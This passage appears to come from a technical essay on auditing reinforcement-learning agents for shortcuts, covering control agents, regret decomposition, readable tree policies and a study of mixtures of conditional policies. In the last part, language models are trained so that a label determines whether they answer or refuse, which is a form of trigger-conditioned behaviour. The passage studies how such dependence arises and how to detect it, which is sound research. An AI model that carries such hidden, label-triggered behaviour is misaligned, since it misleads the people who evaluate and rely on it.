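The lamp influences the control agent more in the top band than elsewhere, even though it was useless in every band. The reason might be the extra episodes or something about how the top band looks. Whatever the reason, this bias exists without the correlation and accounts for only 0.10 of the original 0.60, so it can't explain most of the peak. The subtraction assumes that the separate effects are additive, which may not hold near 0 or 1, so the auditor should repeat it with log-odds.

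For the moved-correlation agent, the top band still has twice as many episodes as any other, but its influence is only 0.11. The bottom band has no more episodes than before, yet its influence rises from 0.03 to 0.52. The peak moves when only the lamp's placement changes, so neither the number of episodes nor the layout of the top band can explain it. The differences from the control also depend almost entirely on the agreement rate. They were 0.50 and 0.49 where the lamp was right 95% of the time, 0.16 and 0.15 where it was right 70% of the time, and at most 0.01 where it was useless.

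| Explanation for the top band's peak | Does the control agent exclude it? | Does the moved-correlation agent exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| More training episodes | Only if they act without the correlation | Yes |
| Low confidence in the top band | Yes, if the control agent is equally unsure there | Yes |
| A wall that hides the goal in the top band | No | Yes, if the goal is visible in the bottom band |
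| A bias that exists without the correlation | Yes | Yes |
| Unfamiliar edits | No | No |

Neither test rules out the possibility that the agent is reacting to unfamiliar states, because moving the correlation also changes which states are rare. In the moved-correlation agent's training, the lamp was opposite the goal in only 10 of every 200 bottom-band episodes, so a swap there creates an unusual state. The control agent saw both arrangements equally often, so neither was unusual for it. To distinguish a shortcut from a reaction to unfamiliar states, the auditor still has to rely on the direction of the change and on the edit that favours neither side.

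Moving the correlation to the bottom band also lowers the overall agreement rate from 72% to 63%, because that band has only half as many episodes as the top one. If the agent learned a single rule for all bands, or if reliance appears only above some threshold, this drop could weaken the lamp's influence everywhere. Training another agent with both the correlation and the extra episodes moved to the bottom band would restore the 72%. In tasks where the agent's own behaviour creates correlations, the auditor should recalculate the regional rates from each new agent's log, because they may not match the rates the designers set.

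The test would be stronger if the auditor drew the order of the four rates at random before each new training run, because every order would then be equally likely. With one agent and fixed correlations, a perfect match between the maps has a p-value of 1/12, and even that is doubtful because neighbouring bands may make some orders more likely than others. If two randomised runs both gave the best possible match, the p-value would be 1/12 × 1/12, or about 0.7%.

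A failure to move the shortcut would be harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues moved their search-related tags from the factual questions to the maths questions, where the obvious tool was Python. The tags then raised Python use on factual questions by at most 2.2 points, less than the 3.2 points for the same tag and questions in a model trained without tags. But the original effect on searches was real, and the model may not have learned to use Python well enough. An auditor should therefore check that the new agent can find the goal in the bottom band before concluding anything from a low influence there.

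Continuing to train the finished agent with a useless lamp wouldn't produce a proper control, although it would take less compute. The agent could keep its preference for the lamp, as Brown and Young's agents kept their early preferences, and the auditor would then mistake what remained of the shortcut for a bias that had existed without the correlation.

Retraining also tests the training procedure rather than the agent under audit. If nine in ten new agents have their peak wherever the correlation is strongest, the original agent probably acquired its peak the same way, but it could be an exception.

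### Agents that can see only some features

A method for finding shortcuts should give the right answer for agents whose dependence on shortcuts is already known. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) built several such agents by filtering what they could see. In its small mazes, the agent must pick up a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. The door is at the north end, the centre or the south end of a wall. In training, the key and door were always red when the door was at the north end, green when it was in the centre and blue when it was at the south end. In testing, they were always grey.

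One filter, HideColors, turned every key and door grey, so the agent couldn't learn to use their colour. Another, HideDoor, added false doors in the same colour as the real one, so the agent could use only colour. The Identity agent received the image unchanged and could use either colour or location.

The researchers measured each agent's regret, which is the difference between the best achievable score and the agent's own. They also divided the regret in the grey mazes into two parts. Each agent has an encoder, which turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, and a decision network, which uses that list to choose an action. Let V be the score in the grey mazes, ρ and π the original encoder and decision network, and ρ* and π* the networks after training both in the grey mazes. If π′ is a decision network retrained there with the original encoder, then

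decision regret = V(ρ, π′) − V(ρ, π),

recognition regret = V(ρ*, π*) − V(ρ, π′).

High decision regret means the encoder passed on the information the agent needed but the decision network misused it. High recognition regret means the encoder discarded that information.

| Agent | Regret in training | Regret in grey mazes | Decision regret | Recognition regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HideColors | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
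| HideDoor | 0.070 | 0.837 | 0.230 | 0.607 |
| Identity | 0.002 | 0.911 | 0.647 | 0.264 |

HideDoor and Identity did about equally badly in the grey mazes, although HideDoor had to rely on colour and Identity could see the door. Their similar scores could mislead an auditor into concluding that both had learned to follow colour. Retraining only Identity's decision network recovered most of its loss, so its encoder must usually have kept the door's location. The encoder also represented nearly every combination of colour and location as a different maze, and the grey ones were the most different of all. A large part of Identity's failure therefore looks like a response to an unfamiliar colour, the same problem that unfamiliar edits create for the lamp. But both parts of Identity's regret varied widely between runs, so this may not be true of every Identity agent.

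Swapping one training colour for another would be a better test than replacing it with grey. If the auditor paints a south door and its key red, an agent that follows colour should head north, while a confused agent should show no consistent direction. The measured influence of colour must be exactly zero for HideColors, because its filter removes colour, and should be large for HideDoor. A measure that fails either check should not be used on Identity, whose dependence on colour is unknown. The researchers applied the same idea to Pong, where an agent that saw only a frame counter played well in training but failed from new starting states.

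An auditor can use these agents to validate a measure of influence, but not a regional map, because the training colour never varied within each door location and so no regional correlation exists. A small fix would be to add a filter that hides the goal only in the top band of the lamp maze. The agent would then have to rely on the lamp there and could ignore it elsewhere. The auditor could test whether the method recovers this map, which the filter largely determines in advance.

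Hüyük and colleagues also tried to repair Identity by making its encoder's output smaller, hoping it would drop irrelevant details. Decision regret fell, but when the output was cut from 64 channels to fewer than about 16, the encoder came to rely on colour and recognition regret rose sharply, and total regret didn't improve. The training mazes were the same throughout, so the correlation alone didn't determine what the agent depended on. The control agent for the lamp maze must therefore have the same network as the original.

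The type of learner may also matter. *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested agents that had to pick up one of three coloured balls, with a red box beside the target, beside another ball, or absent. According to SHAP values, the neural network relied heavily on the squares around the target, while a policy made of boosted decision trees relied mainly on the target itself and the instruction. The paper concludes that the network, unlike the trees, had learned a spurious correlation. SHAP values are weak evidence for this, since they can assign importance to a feature because of its correlations, and an agent also has good reason to use information about the squares it must cross to reach the ball. Moving only the box would test the claim directly.

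### Policies whose rules can be read

A reader can see which features a decision tree depends on without any statistics. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) explains that each split in an ordinary tree uses a single feature, so one can trace how the tree reaches every decision. Suppose a tree for the lamp maze first splits on whether the goal is in the top band, then on the lamp's side if it is and the goal's side if it isn't. This tree has a shortcut only in the top band. A tree that splits only on the lamp's side has one everywhere.

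*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree directly as the policy. The usual alternative is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to its behaviour, but the fitted tree may play quite differently. The researchers used Cohen's d to compare rewards before and after this conversion. It expresses a difference in standard deviations and counts as large above 0.8. Cohen's d was 3.4 for fitted trees of depth five and 2.5 for depth eight, but close to zero for SYMPOL. The rules in a fitted tree may therefore not be the rules the network follows.

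Researchers used SYMPOL, which trains decision trees as policies, in DistShift, a small grid in which the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal. In training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The tree's average reward was 0.939, close to the 0.951 of an ordinary neural network, but none of its rules involved the goal. The agent had learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, it got stuck. They report that neural network policies failed in the same way, although their training scores would not have revealed the problem.

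They then retrained the tree with the goal and the lava in random positions. Under the new rules, the agent avoided lava and walls, recognised the goal and moved into it, and solved the randomised mazes. This agent was in effect a control, because random placement removed the link between following the wall and reaching the goal. The change in the rules is good evidence that the fixed layout had produced the old ones. It doesn't show whether the fixed goal or the fixed lava was responsible, since the researchers randomised both at once. They could separate the two by randomising only one. They could also test whether the rule depends on the correlation by fixing the goal in a different corner and checking whether the retrained agent follows whichever wall leads there.

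The wall-following tree is also a real example of a shortcut that isn't confined to one region, since the agent applied the same rule along its whole route. Because the tree is readable, an auditor can calculate influence exactly by following each state and its edited copy through the splits and comparing the resulting actions. The resulting map would be a reference for testing methods intended for neural networks.

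### Models built from conditional policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer another possible source of agents with known behaviour. They began with small language models and multiple-choice science questions, each labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They trained a model on written examples of two policies. One, named Alice, answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while the other, Bob, does the reverse. After this training, the model followed each policy about equally often.

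They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions differed only in the label. Training on B had the opposite result. They repeated each experiment with five seeds and found the same pattern with three other language models. The pattern also held when they replaced the labels with two different question collections, so it doesn't depend on an artificial label.

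Like the moved-correlation agent, these models change their behaviour by region when the training changes, and the researchers know in advance which region should fail. A larger version has six labels and 20 policies, and each policy answers questions with three of the labels and refuses the rest. After training on A, D and F, the model answered about 60% of those questions correctly and none of the others. In principle, an auditor who didn't know the training labels could use this as a blind test. A method that picked three labels at random would be right one time in 20 on average.

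The test would show whether a method can find the affected regions, but not whether it can explain how the dependence arose. The written examples taught the model to distinguish between the labels before reinforcement learning began, and reinforcement learning then selected one of the existing policies. Every question in the reinforcement learning data carried the same label, so an auditor who had only that data would find no correlation between the label and the right answer, and might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't have learned the dependence from training.

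Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse a simple mathematical model of this selection, and it complicates the use of a control agent. Let wᵢ be the weight of policy i in the mixture, r* the highest average reward of any policy, and r̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. If two policies i and j both earn r*, the ratio of their weights changes at the rate

d/dt ln(wᵢ / wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − r̄).

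The policy that starts with the larger weight therefore gains on the other for as long as the mixture earns less than r*. If the lamp had always been on the goal's side, following the lamp and following the goal would have earned the same reward, and a slight initial preference for the lamp would have grown. The control agent would show only the slight preference. Subtracting that preference would attribute all of the growth to the correlation, although the growth also depended on the initial bias.

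With an agreement rate of 95%, the same model predicts that the agent will eventually stop following the lamp, because doing so earns less reward than following the goal. The invented agent's shortcut would then be a temporary stage in its training. The model assumes that the policies themselves never change, which isn't true of a network learning from scratch, but an auditor can test the prediction by measuring the lamp's influence in copies of the agent saved at different points in training.

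A final experiment gives another reason to train control agents from scratch. The researchers labelled questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and taught a model three policies, which stopped answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 mostly selected the policy that stopped after 2025, and further training on questions labelled 2026 selected the one that stopped after 2026. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 remained at zero throughout. Each round corrected the model's behaviour in the region it covered, but the model still depended on the year.
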